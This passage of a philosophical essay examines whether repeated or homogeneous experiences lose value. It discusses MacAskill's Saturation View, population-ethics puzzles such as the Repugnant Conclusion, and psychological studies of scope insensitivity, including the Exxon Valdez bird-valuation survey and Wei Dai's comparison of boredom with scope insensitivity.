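The experiments by Ratner and colleagues, in which people switched away from their favourite songs, are harder to interpret because the results fit two explanations. The listeners may have misjudged what they would enjoy, or they may have valued a varied sequence and accepted less pleasure to get it, as one would expect on MacAskill's view.

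MacAskill presents his claim about "most of us" as his own judgement, not a survey result. In his replies he says more cautiously that "a lot of people" would reject the repetition, and he accepts that some readers do not share his intuition about variety between lives. According to the draft, he is commissioning research on people's intuitions, but it concerns lives in which great joy and great suffering almost cancel out.

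Researchers could test the thought experiment more carefully by surveying people about how much they would enjoy the thousandth repeat, then separately analyzing those who answered "as much as the first". If this group chose variety as often as everyone else, expected boredom would be a poor explanation for their preference for variety. Researchers could also vary how much enjoyment people had to give up for variety, from 1 percent to 50 percent, and whether the repeated unit was a moment or a century.

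Even if a large majority of people favored variety, that would show only that they want it. That might be enough for a designer who wants an agent to give people the lives they prefer, but one who wants the agent to pursue what is good would still need a reason to think that variety is good.

### Three reasons to want variety

Variety could be good in itself, help people get other good things, or serve as a hedge against being wrong about what is good. MacAskill considers whether the last two could explain away the intuition that variety matters. He accepts that both are often good reasons for variety, but he does not think they account for the whole intuition.

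People have many instrumental reasons to vary what they do. Variety helps them learn, keeps their pleasures from fading, and builds skills they can use if their circumstances change. An agent with additive utility can account for these benefits without a repetition discount, and adding one could count the same effect twice. For example, a listener might enjoy the tenth play of a song a tenth as much as the first. A 1/k discount would divide the value of that play by ten again, leaving it at a hundredth of the first, although the listener's boredom would justify only the reduction to a tenth.

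Hedging is a weaker reason for variety than it may seem. Suppose an agent has 100 periods to divide between music and friendship, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that only music matters and a 40 percent chance that only friendship does. If each period counts equally, spending all 100 on music has an expected value of 60, while splitting them equally has an expected value of 50. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore spends its whole life on music. Splitting the time would guarantee that half of it goes to something valuable, but the agent gives that guarantee no extra weight.

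The agent has a reason to divide its time if each additional period of an activity adds less value than the last. If value grows as the square root of the number of periods, the best plan gives about 69 periods to music and 31 to friendship. If the agent expects to find out soon which activity matters, it could also wait for that evidence, which requires keeping both activities available but not spending much time on each.

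The designer faces a similar uncertainty about variety itself. Suppose an agent will live for a billion periods, and the designer does not know whether repeated songs keep their full value or lose a tenth with each play. If repeats keep their value, rotating the three songs yields 9 billion instead of 10 billion, a loss of 10 percent. If repeats lose value, playing one song forever yields 100 instead of 270, a loss of 63 percent. Rotation looks safer when the losses are compared as percentages, but in absolute terms it risks losing a billion units to avoid a possible loss of 170. To hedge between the two views, the designer must first decide how a unit of value on one compares with a unit on the other.

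If a repeated experience is as enjoyable as the first, and the agent has nothing left to learn and no doubt about what is valuable, the only reason to discount the repeat would be that variety is good in itself. MacAskill thinks variety is good in itself within a single life, and argues that, if so, it should also matter at least somewhat between lives.

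## The view that a good world needs variety

The Saturation View, which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, applies a repetition discount to everything that exists. On this view, an experience adds less value to the world when many similar experiences exist, no matter who has them. The discounts described so far depend instead on the agent's own past, such as whether it has already heard a song. MacAskill and Tarsney plan to turn the first version, a Forethought draft from April 2026, into a joint paper.

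The main rival to this view is the total view, on which a world's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, or how well things go for them. This applies additive utility to whole worlds, so the trillionth copy of a happy life adds as much value as the first.

### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill asks readers to compare two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ in body, personality, interests and achievements, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history. MacAskill thinks Variety is better. Nearly all prominent theories in population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different people in them, accept two principles that together imply the opposite:

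- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and everyone is at least as well off in the first and someone is better off, the first is better.
- **Anonymity:** if two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety has three people, with welfare levels of 10, 9 and 8. The proof has three steps:

1. Raise the second and third person to 10 while keeping all three lives as different as before. By Pareto, this new world is better than Variety.
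2. Homogeneity also has three people at 10, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as the new world.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

Anyone who prefers Variety has to reject one of the first two steps. Under the Saturation View, step 1 holds because the kinds of life stay the same and only welfare rises. Step 2 fails because the two worlds have the same welfare levels but differ in variety. MacAskill keeps restricted versions of both principles, which apply only when the worlds contain the same kinds of life.

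Nobody has had to choose between such worlds so far. Digital minds could change that, because their makers could search for the design that produces the most welfare per unit of resources and then copy it endlessly. On the total view, no other use of the same resources would be better. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether several designs might tie. They might, and a mixture would then be as good as a monoculture on the total view, but the slightest difference in efficiency would make copies of one design better.

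Other readers doubt that copies could be so well off. If a good life needs friends who are different from oneself, the smallest unit worth copying may be a whole community. One of these readers finds a universe of copied, improved Earths much less objectionable than a universe of copied individuals. This suggests that some of the dislike of Homogeneity comes from picturing lives with little in them. On the total view, however, the best outcome would still be to repeat whichever community scored highest.

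### From one life to many

MacAskill needs a further step to extend his argument from variety within a life to variety between lives. He takes this step from the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, who proposed judging a world by imagining that one had to live through every life in it. Someone who did this in Homogeneity would live the same life over and over.

A LessWrong commenter on the Forethought replies challenges this comparison. People judge their own lives as wholes, rather than just accumulating as many good things as possible. Plans and memories connect the parts of a life, but nobody in Homogeneity remembers having been anyone else. A person could therefore want variety in their own life and see no reason to want it across strangers.

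MacAskill also argues that some goods seem to have special value the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. But both examples have other explanations. A replica takes far less imagination than the original, and later explorers had a known route to follow. Two copies of a joyful experience do not differ in this way, since each is equally good for the person who has it. As a counterexample, a commenter on Forethought's summary of the draft sees no extra value in a polar bear walking a route no bear has walked before, if its welfare is exactly what it would have been on any other route.

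The idea is much older than the Saturation View. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2022) traces it at least to Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, two angels are not necessarily better than an angel and a stone. Baum and Owe examined their own intuitions about several imaginary cases, including a genie who could turn the cosmos into whatever is valuable. They concluded that many kinds of diversity are good in themselves, but perhaps only weakly compared with other values. If so, diversity could be a reason to prefer one of two equally happy worlds, but not a reason to sacrifice a lot of happiness.

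Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that MacAskill has the relationship backwards, and that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living differently, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". This is a good reason to keep a society varied while anything remains to be discovered, but not to prefer Variety in a comparison that already specifies how good every life is.

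### How the formula works

The Saturation View calculates the value of a world in five steps.

1. **Types.** Every experience has a type and a level of welfare. The type includes such things as whether the experience is joyful or awe-filled, which senses it involves and what it is about. Welfare is not part of the type.
2. **Distance.** A number d(t, s) measures how different type t is from type s. How to choose the types and distances is a large question in itself.
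3. **Intensity.** Each experience adds its welfare to its own type and smaller amounts to similar types. The intensity at type s is

   I(s) = Σ u × κ(d(t, s)/R)

   where the sum runs over all experiences, u is an experience's welfare and t its type. The function κ falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at distance R, so an experience has no effect on types further away than that.
4. **Saturation.** A saturation function φ turns intensity into a number between 0 and 1. It rises steeply at first and then flattens.
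5. **Value.** The value of the world is

   V = Σ C(s) × φ(I(s))

   where the sum runs over all types and C(s) is the most value that type s can ever contribute.

If types vary continuously, an integral replaces the last sum. Bad experiences have their own intensity. The simplest version of the view treats them the same way as good ones and subtracts the result, although MacAskill regards suffering as the view's hardest problem.

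He pictures the types as points on a dark colour wheel, with a lamp above each point. Each good experience sends current to its own lamp and to the lamps nearby. More current makes a lamp brighter, but only up to a limit, so the best way to light the wheel is to spread the current around. For good experiences, the value is a submodular function, like the length of road in the drone's photographs.

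Baum and Owe cite a definition of diversity with three parts: the number of categories, how evenly things are divided among them, and how different the categories are. All three raise the value of a world under MacAskill's formula.

### A world with nine types

To show the formula at work, MacAskill uses a grid of three by three cells, one for each type. The centre cell is for experiences with welfare very close to zero, and the eight outer cells are for all others. An outer experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A centre experience affects only the centre. The saturation function is

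φ(x) = x/(x + 1)

so an intensity of 1 gives 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and no intensity gives as much as 1. With nine cells, the value of any world stays below 9.

Suppose a world has two experiences of one corner type, with welfare 3 and 5. Their total of 8 is divided equally among the corner cell and the three cells it touches, so each gets 2. A third experience, with welfare 6, belongs to a neighbouring type in the middle of a side. It adds 1 to each of six cells, including the same four. Four cells now have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, for a value of 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. A bad experience with welfare −4 in another corner subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world's value is therefore 2, compared with 10 on the total view.

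A monoculture can do no better than repeat one of the side types, which reach six cells. If its total welfare is W, its value is

6 × (W/6)/(W/6 + 1) = 6W/(W + 6)

which approaches 6 without reaching it. A varied world that divides the same welfare equally among the eight outer types reaches all nine cells.

| Total welfare | Monoculture of a side type | Equal mix of eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
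| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| 6,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

At low total welfare, the varied world is only slightly better. As welfare grows, the monoculture's value levels off and the gap widens to almost 3. A varied world with a total welfare of 20 has a value of 6.04, so it is better than every possible monoculture. For example, eight different experiences with a welfare of 2.5 each would outweigh a trillion copies of one experience with a welfare of 10.

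### Why a second copy still counts

In the nine-cell world, an experience of a side type with welfare 6 adds 3 to the value of an empty world, and an exact copy adds only 1 more. MacAskill does not want such a steep discount. In his replies to Forethought readers, he says that two copies of a blissful life are much better than one. The full view therefore includes what he calls soft saturation, meaning that value grows almost in proportion to welfare until there are very many similar experiences.

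One way to achieve this is to stretch the same curve. If a type takes a trillion copies to reach half its maximum value, the second copy adds only about two parts in a trillion less value than the first, and the trillionth still adds a quarter as much as the first. MacAskill's example of a suitable scale is trillions of trillions of trillions of copies.

The other way is to change the shape of the curve to

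φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

With k = 1, this is the curve of the nine-cell world. With k = 10, it is almost a straight line up to half the maximum, where a further copy still adds 99.9 percent as much as the first. The value of a further copy then drops quickly, to 47 percent of the first copy's value when the intensity reaches 1 and to about 0.05 percent when it reaches 2.

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) treats copies very differently. It concerns what an agent has reason to care about for its own sake, and it weights everyone's wellbeing by how much of the agent's identity they carry. Identical copies share the credit for what they have in common, so a thousand copies, each with a wellbeing of 8, contribute 8 in total, the same as one copy.

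With soft saturation, the Saturation View agrees almost exactly with the total view about any world of ordinary size. MacAskill compares this to Newton's physics, which works well until speeds or masses become extreme. But this also makes the view of little use to a single long-lived agent. On his suggested scale, someone who replayed their best minute for a billion years would still be far from saturating its type, and every replay would count almost in full.

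Yet MacAskill supports the view partly by claiming that most people would refuse such a life. If they are right to refuse because repetition lowers its value, saturation must begin after far fewer repeats than he suggests. He could answer that repetition should be discounted differently when judging what is good for a person and what is good for the world, but then the case of a single life would be weaker evidence about worlds.

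The draft's other default assumption is that each experience affects only a tiny fraction of all types. The best possible world would then need an enormous range of lives or experiences. MacAskill uses this to answer Grace, who thought a good future would be fairly easy to specify. Even a future full of joyful and varied human lives might realize only a small share of the possible value if it left out minds very unlike human ones. He also suggests that variety could be a public good. If everyone pursued the best life for themselves, they might all choose the same one, and the world would be worse than if they had agreed to live differently.

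### The Repugnant Conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in the 1980s that, on the total view, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than any population with wonderful lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 100 have the same total as 100 trillion people with a welfare of 0.01, so one more barely good life makes the second world better.

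Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid this conclusion, because two plausible steps also lead to it. The argument starts with a large, very happy population. The first step makes everyone slightly happier and adds a great many people whose lives are barely worth living, which hardly seems to make the world worse. The second step evens out everyone's welfare while raising the average a little, which seems to make the world better. The result is a vast population with barely good lives that seems better than the original population.

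In the nine-cell world, MacAskill starts with 10⁴⁹ experiences of each outer type, all with welfare 10, which brings the value close to 9. The first step, adding 10¹⁰⁰ experiences with welfare 0.001 to the centre cell and making everyone else happier, is harmless because it brings the value even closer to 9. He objects to the second step, evening out welfare, because it would eliminate eight of the nine types. If every experience had a welfare near zero, they would all belong in the centre cell, and the value of the world could not exceed 1.

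This result depends on an added assumption, which MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the landscape of types. Without it, the formula leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose barely good experiences could belong to the outer types and spread as other experiences do. Then 10¹⁰⁰ of them, divided equally among the eight types, would have the same variety as the original happy population and more total welfare, so the formula would rank them as better. The same LessWrong discussion includes this objection.

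MacAskill defends the assumption by arguing that some experiences, such as creative insight or awe at something sublime, cannot exist in a barely good form. He sees no reason to think that many types of experience exist only in that form. A commenter on the summary replies that barely good lives might just as well be the more diverse ones, and that nobody has measured the diversity of either kind of life.

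MacAskill's other defence is that types and distances are only tools for expressing which kinds of variety are worth having, so he may choose them to fit considered moral judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. This makes the view consistent but weakens one argument for it. He counts avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion as a reason to value variety, but on this defence he chose the types and distances partly to avoid it. Cosmos Institute similarly objects that the whole map of types will always give the results its designers want.

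Another reader of the Forethought newsletter points out that a life with many ups and downs can include every kind of ecstasy and agony and still be barely worth living on balance. A population of such lives could therefore be as varied as anyone wanted. MacAskill accepts this version of the Repugnant Conclusion and does not find it repugnant. He could avoid it by making whole lives the unit of value, but the view would then tend to favour helping people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even when those with common lives were worse off and would gain more.

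### Gambles on tiny chances of vast value

On the total view, an agent that maximizes expected value should give up any guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, which philosophers call fanaticism. For example, it should prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of an outcome worth more than 10²¹ to a guaranteed outcome worth 1 billion.

The Saturation View avoids it because the value of a world has a maximum. A gamble that yields a good outcome with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is worth at most p times that maximum. In the nine-cell world, an agent with a guaranteed value of 6 should refuse any such gamble with less than a two-thirds chance of success.

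MacAskill also considers a chain of gambles that each look reasonable. Each gamble carries a 0.1 percent risk of losing everything and otherwise multiplies total welfare by ten. On the total view, an agent should accept every one, but after 50,000 rounds it will almost certainly have lost everything. Suppose an agent in the nine-cell world starts with a total welfare of 6, divided equally among the eight outer types, and keeps the same mix throughout. The first four gambles raise the expected value from 3.49 to 8.96. The fifth would lower it to 8.95, because the world is so close to its maximum value that multiplying welfare by ten again adds less than the added risk subtracts.

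The ceiling prevents fanaticism, but a preference for variety does not require one. One of the newsletter's readers asks why the saturation function should not be a logarithm, which also flattens but keeps growing forever. With a logarithm, a varied world would still be better than a monoculture with the same total welfare, but fanaticism would return because a large enough monoculture would be better than any given varied world. Among the count discounts, the 0.9 rule likewise has a ceiling for each type, while the 1/k rule has none.

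MacAskill argues for a ceiling on the grounds that no number of copies of a single good experience could be better than some very large and varied world of excellent ones. People who accept that Variety is better than Homogeneity may still reject this stronger claim. If there are infinitely many types of experience, a ceiling for each type is not enough to limit total value, so MacAskill also assumes that the maximum values of all the types add up to a finite number.

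### Does anyone gain from the variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks it is obvious that Homogeneity is better. He argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making some people's lives worse, and that "absolutely no one benefits from this variety". He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that we should judge a utopia by how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

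MacAskill replies that the claim is about the pattern of lives in the world as a whole, not about whether each person is better off in Variety. He adds that anyone who insists on the Pareto principle in every case must also deny that nature, art or knowledge has any value apart from its effects on welfare. His other reply is only as strong as its comparison between the people in a world and the moments in a life.

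*The Reified Referent*, a later essay, develops Thornley's point with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first person has a foot massage and the second has a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world to the other. The Saturation View implies that the first world is better, though only slightly if saturation is soft. According to the essay, this makes sense only if one imagines an observer who looks into both rooms and enjoys the contrast, and no such observer exists.

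The obvious reply is that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's welfare either. The essay's answer is that adding up welfare counts only things that people really feel, whereas the Saturation View lowers the value of a joy because of a relation that nobody feels. Commenters objected that adding is one method among several, so a person who prefers it to averaging or to helping the worst off has already made a judgement about worlds. A commenter on *The Reified Referent* also thinks an empty universe is worse than it could have been, even though no one exists to be worse off.

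Baum and Owe discuss a case that challenges the other side. In 2002, Neil Levy imagined a machine that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority culture. They may be better off afterwards, but the disappearance of their culture still seems bad. Many people evidently think a world can become worse even when no individual is worse off. But Levy argued that the loss seems too bad to be only a loss of diversity, since many other cultures would remain. The case therefore supports values beyond welfare more clearly than it supports variety.

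Thornley's objection gets stronger as the sacrifice grows. In the nine-cell world, a varied population with a total welfare of 20 is better than a monoculture with a total of 600, which means giving up 97 percent of the welfare for variety. Soft saturation restricts such trades to astronomically large populations but does not rule them out.

### Inequality

A commenter named Vitalik asks about a world of a billion equally well-off people with medium-good lives. If more resources become available, the Saturation View might imply that they should all go to one person, because the world already has plenty of medium-good lives and no tycoons.

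MacAskill concedes that this can happen, but only if the extra resources change what the tycoon's life or experiences are like. Welfare is not part of the type, so making someone better off does not in itself add variety. Among experiences of the same type, welfare levels of 2 and 10 produce the same intensity as two levels of 6. The view can also favour the worse off, for example by taking the square root of each welfare level before adding them up. The two levels of 6 then produce an intensity of 4.90, compared with 4.58 for the levels of 2 and 10.

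Diminishing returns within each type can strongly favour new types over existing ones. With the nine-cell curve, one more unit of intensity raises a type that already has 9 units from 0.9 to 0.909, but it raises an empty type from 0 to 0.5, which is 55 times the increase. One of the newsletter's readers gives an extreme example: if enough people have already lived in perfect bliss and nobody has ever eaten an M&M or anything like it, giving one person an M&M could be better than giving bliss to any number of others.

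Low-welfare confinement does not answer this, because it limits only how much small pleasures can add in total, and the first of them can still outweigh another copy of bliss. MacAskill could set a very low maximum for such trivial types, but if it is above zero, another copy of a sufficiently saturated kind of bliss will be worth less than the first small pleasure. The scale of soft saturation is a better defence, because it puts such cases far outside anything people have experience of judging. MacAskill thinks the general trade-off is no worse than the one faced by anyone who values art, who may also prefer an unequal world with great art to an equal world without any.

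### Saturation in an infinite universe

If the universe already contains infinite happiness, ending world hunger and causing a famine both leave the total infinite, so the total view cannot rank one above the other. The Saturation View can still rank some outcomes if the universe lacks some types of happy life. Under the Saturation View, adding a few very different happy lives to an infinite monoculture makes the world better, because they supply types that more of the same lives cannot.

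But if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible type of experience may already exist infinitely many times. Several readers object that every type would then be fully saturated, so nothing anyone did could make the world better or worse. MacAskill grants in the draft that this "may well be the world we live in". One option he gives is to accept the result and regard such a world as perfect.

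He leans towards another, which uses hyperreal numbers. These include infinite numbers that differ from one another, so that ω + 1 is larger than ω, and infinitesimals, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If a type has an intensity of ω, the nine-cell curve gives it a value of ω/(ω + 1), which is very slightly below 1. One more unit of intensity adds

1/((ω + 1)(ω + 2))

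This is infinitesimal but positive, so a good act still makes the world better. It can break ties between acts whose outcomes have equal ordinary value.

In a random infinite universe, some types of experience will be more common than others. If one type is ten times as common as another, then under the repair the same formula makes one more instance of the rarer type worth about a hundred times as much. The best thing to do on Earth would then depend on which experiences are rare across the whole universe, which nobody can find out. This is an extreme case of the objection that distant lives should not affect the value of a life here.

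Tarsney's *Non-additive axiologies in large worlds* argues that theories that do not simply add up welfare can nearly agree with an additive theory when there is a large enough population that nobody's choices affect. For example, if a theory ranks worlds by average welfare, adding a few people to a huge population changes the average almost exactly in proportion to the difference between their total welfare and that of the same number of average people. The Saturation View behaves similarly in a large finite universe. Small changes add up in the ordinary way, but each type has its own weight, which depends on how much of it already exists.

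## The view that repeated outcomes keep their full value

Defenders of additive utility think an outcome's value usually depends only on what it does for the people it affects. On this view, a lifeboat crew's hundredth rescue is worth as much as its first, because the crew's earlier rescues don't change how much the swimmer benefits.

A repetition discount on rescues would give an agent bad priorities. Suppose its first rescue from drowning is worth 1, and each later one is worth 10% less than the one before. After fifty rescues, the next is worth about 0.005, and all future rescues from drowning are together worth at most about 0.05. If rescues from fire count as a separate type, the agent would rather make its first rescue from a fire than save any number of people from drowning. The value of a rescue would also depend on who carried it out, so a new agent would be credited with nearly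 two hundred times as much good as the experienced one for saving the same swimmer.

The rescue example is a weaker argument against a discount that depends on everything in the world than against one that depends on a single agent's past. Suppose the value of a world grew only as the square root of the number of people alive. With eight billion people, saving the hundredth person would add about six parts in a billion less than saving the first. Someone could treat every rescue they will ever hear of as equally valuable and still think that lives count for less in astronomical numbers.

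### What people would pay to save birds

People's concern often fails to grow in step with the number of lives at stake, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). Contingent valuation surveys put a price on things nobody sells, such as the survival of wild birds, by asking people what they would pay for them. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the government to use such a survey to claim damages, and it paid for research into whether the method was accurate.

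The researchers gave questionnaires to adults in two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaires described migrating waterfowl that die after landing in ponds of waste oil, and proposed a rule that would make the owners cover the ponds. Depending on the version, the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year. Each person saw only one version and wrote down how much they would pay.

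| Deaths prevented each year | People | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean payment by only a tenth. The answers varied widely, from nothing to $1,550, so the study could have missed a true increase of up to about $37, though it would have detected a hundredfold one. But a hundredfold increase would have meant an average of $8,000 for the largest number of birds, which few shoppers could afford, so even someone who valued every bird equally might not have paid in proportion.

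Desvousges had expected the survey to pass this test. In a companion experiment with 1,607 people, those who named their own amount offered more for a programme against small oil spills than for one against all spills. When the researchers instead asked people whether they would pay $1,000, 34 percent agreed, but only 3 percent of those who named their own amount offered that much. Answers this inconsistent are poor evidence of how much people value birds.

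### Objections to the bird study

Carson (2012) points out in *Contingent Valuation* that the questionnaires also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Carson thinks many professional ecologists would have answered as the shoppers did. The wording made a large difference look small, since 2,000 birds are about 0.02 percent of the population if 200,000 are about 2 percent. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the survey in a mall with shares of 1 percent and 10 percent, people offered significantly more to protect the larger share.

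Carson also found 30 tests in which separate groups offered more for a larger benefit than for a smaller one. In two large surveys with face-to-face interviews, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one about a conservation zone in Australia, people offered almost twice as much for the larger benefit. Both sides had a stake in the result, since Exxon funded the bird study and Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment for the same spill. The argument has continued, and the OECD notes that the economist Jerry Hausman, a long-time critic of contingent valuation, called it "hopeless" in 2012.

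Carson's evidence shows that scope insensitivity is not inevitable, but it does not show that people value lives additively. People pass these tests if they offer more money to save more birds, even if they value each extra bird less than the one before. They may also care about the share of the population that survives, in which case the value they place on saving a bird depends on how many other birds there are.

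A person who cares about each animal might also have other reasons not to offer more. Carson mentions that people may doubt the government can deliver a very large project, and that they may welcome a few more wolves but not a great many. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study with Desvousges and colleagues, noted in 2010 that each person saw only one number, whereas shoppers can usually compare options. He cited later research in which people who could compare several levels of a benefit responded more to its size.

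With human lives, a preference for saving a larger share is harder to defend. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. The same number of people survive either way, and none of them benefits from being part of a larger fraction. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues have reopened the question by repeating two of the experiments in *Numbing or sensitization?*, so this result should not carry much weight alone.

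### Concern for one person and for many

Newer studies of people in need give mixed results. In *The Effect of the Number and Identification of Recipients on Organ-Donation Decisions*, Harel and Kogut (2021) had people read about a dead donor whose organs had saved either one person or four. Those who read about four were no more willing to donate a dead relative's organs. The most persuasive version identified a single recipient but not the donor.

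Other researchers have found that compassion can grow with the number of victims, though only slightly. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), more than a thousand people rated their feelings towards one child or several. They felt more compassion for the group, contrary to an earlier experiment, but the number of children explained only about 2 percent of the variation in their ratings. *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) reports weaker brain responses to larger numbers of lives at risk or lost in foreign countries.

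According to *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, emotion works like an on/off system that responds to images and stories and is relatively insensitive to numbers. That would explain why one named patient can move people as much as four, but it gives no reason to think that the other three matter less.

### Wei Dai's comparison

In 2009 the computer scientist Wei Dai compared scope insensitivity with boredom. He asked readers what they would pay to see an ordinary film once and to see it 100 times, then what they would pay to save one stranger and to save 100. In both cases, most people would pay less than 100 times as much for the larger number. Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* had described boredom as something to protect, while his *Scope Insensitivity* (2007) had described scope insensitivity as an error.

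Yudkowsky sometimes wrote as if scope insensitivity were a mistake in arithmetic. Dai doubts this, because the brain can multiply by eight in other contexts and scope insensitivity starts with numbers as low as two. He thinks it is more likely an adaptation, like boredom. One reader replied that the brain represents large quantities only roughly, and that one of its systems may lack a skill that another has. Dai answered that multiplying was probably never the emotional system's function.

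Even if Dai is right about where the two failures came from, people still have to decide whether to accept them. Evolution could have produced one tendency that people are glad to have and another that they would rather correct. Psychologists have looked for ways to correct both. In *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, Moche studied a method in which people first say how much they would do for one person in need and then for several. Redden's jelly-bean labels slowed the loss of enjoyment.

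### Feelings and decisions

Dai separates what people feel from what they decide. Saving two lives may not feel twice as good as saving one, but a person can still choose as if it were worth twice as much. "Shut up and multiply", a slogan from Yudkowsky's circle, is advice to value the lives themselves in proportion to their number, rather than the good feeling of saving them. A person can also make the opposite mistake, by treating a film they still love as worthless because they have seen it before.

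*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports an experiment that likewise separated ratings of feeling from choices. In one task, language models rated how good or bad it would feel to gain or lose various sums of money. In another, they chose between a certain sum and a gamble. When nine models rated each sum in isolation, their ratings grew far more slowly than the money. When the sum was a hundred times larger, the rating was about 5.5 times higher in the least extreme case and only about 5 percent higher in the most extreme. A standard estimate from human choices implies a rise of about 57 times. The experiment concerned money, not lives, and such ratings don't prove that a model feels anything. But a designer who based an agent's values on ratings like these would give the agent steeply diminishing returns without having decided to.

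People also have feelings about their feelings. Some wish they had more empathy for strangers. Dai describes a music lover who regrets that a favourite piece no longer moves him and a wife who wishes she were as in love as she used to be. Such people might remove those particular kinds of boredom if they could.

Dai thinks this would be risky. Someone who removed their boredom with only one activity might do that activity over and over. Someone who removed all scope insensitivity might sacrifice everything else they valued to help strangers who cared little about them. Dai expects that, after careful reflection, people would reduce some of their boredoms but not eliminate them, and would become more empathetic without valuing lives in full proportion to their number. Dai does not offer this guess as a solution to the problem.

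### An argument for lives that does not apply to films

Dai accepts for now that the comparison between films and lives fails. It would be absurd for a bored person to watch a film 100 times as if they were still enjoying it, because people don't value watching a film apart from the good feelings it brings. Some people do, however, value strangers' lives apart from their own feelings about saving them. Dai therefore challenges those who would count lives in full proportion to their number to give an argument that doesn't apply equally well to films.

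Several familiar arguments fail because they apply equally to repeated showings of a good film. One is that strangers' lives must be valuable because saving them feels good. Another is that 100 lives are 100 times as many as one.

A better argument is that every rescue gives someone a life they want, whereas a bored viewer gets almost nothing from the hundredth showing of a film. This difference would remain even if every rescue saved the same person, which one reader suggested is the proper comparison with one film shown 100 times. That person would have as much reason to want the hundredth rescue as the first, because they would die without it.

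This argument meets Dai's challenge, but anyone who uses it must also accept that if a viewer enjoys the hundredth showing of a film as much as the first, the hundredth is worth just as much to them. Someone with additive utility over enjoyment can accept this, because they value both films and lives by what the affected person gets from them. Yudkowsky cannot accept it, because he thinks a mind that happily replays one experience forever has lost something important.

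He could answer that the hundred showings belong to one life, whose overall shape matters, while the hundred strangers each have their own life. That would let him value novelty within a life and still count every rescue in full. But it would undermine MacAskill's step from variety within a life to variety between lives.

### Lives that nobody can affect

Defenders of additive utility also argue that lives nobody can affect should make no difference to a choice. Suppose a government is choosing between two policies that would lead to different people being born. Neither policy will change how well the ancient Egyptians lived, so their lives seem irrelevant. Philosophers call this requirement separability. It holds if adding the same unaffected people to both outcomes never changes which outcome is better.

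A discount that applies across lives violates separability. For example, two types of life might be too different to affect each other's value, with each type worth x/(x + 1), where x is its total welfare. In an otherwise empty world, 3 units of type A are worth 0.75 and 2 units of type B are worth 0.67, so creating A is better. If ancient Egypt already contained 3 units of type A, creating 3 more would add only 0.11, so creating B would be much better. Yet the future people in each option would be just as well off as in the first case.

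In the Forethought draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill cites a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, given some standard technical assumptions, only the total view and its close relatives can satisfy separability. The relatives subtract a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding. MacAskill therefore does not try to save separability in general. A world is varied only if its lives differ from one another, so anyone who values variety has to compare them.

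MacAskill replies that the effect occurs only with vast numbers of very similar lives. If the Egyptians' lives were unlike those a government might create now, the values of the two groups add together. He expects this to be the usual case, because he assumes that each experience affects only a tiny part of the range of possible types. Under soft saturation, even lives of the same type normally count almost in full. He contrasts this with an older proposal by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, under which the values of two populations almost never add together.

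MacAskill thinks that if someone had already made trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society, it would be natural to take this into account and create something new instead. But this example fits badly with the scale he suggests for soft saturation, which is trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. On that scale, a trillion copies of one Egyptian life would reduce the value of the next by about two parts in a trillion trillion. Novelty could decide between otherwise equal options, but it could hardly justify giving up any noticeable amount of welfare. For the replicas to matter more than that, the discount would have to begin much earlier, and the Egyptians would then become relevant in more ordinary cases too.

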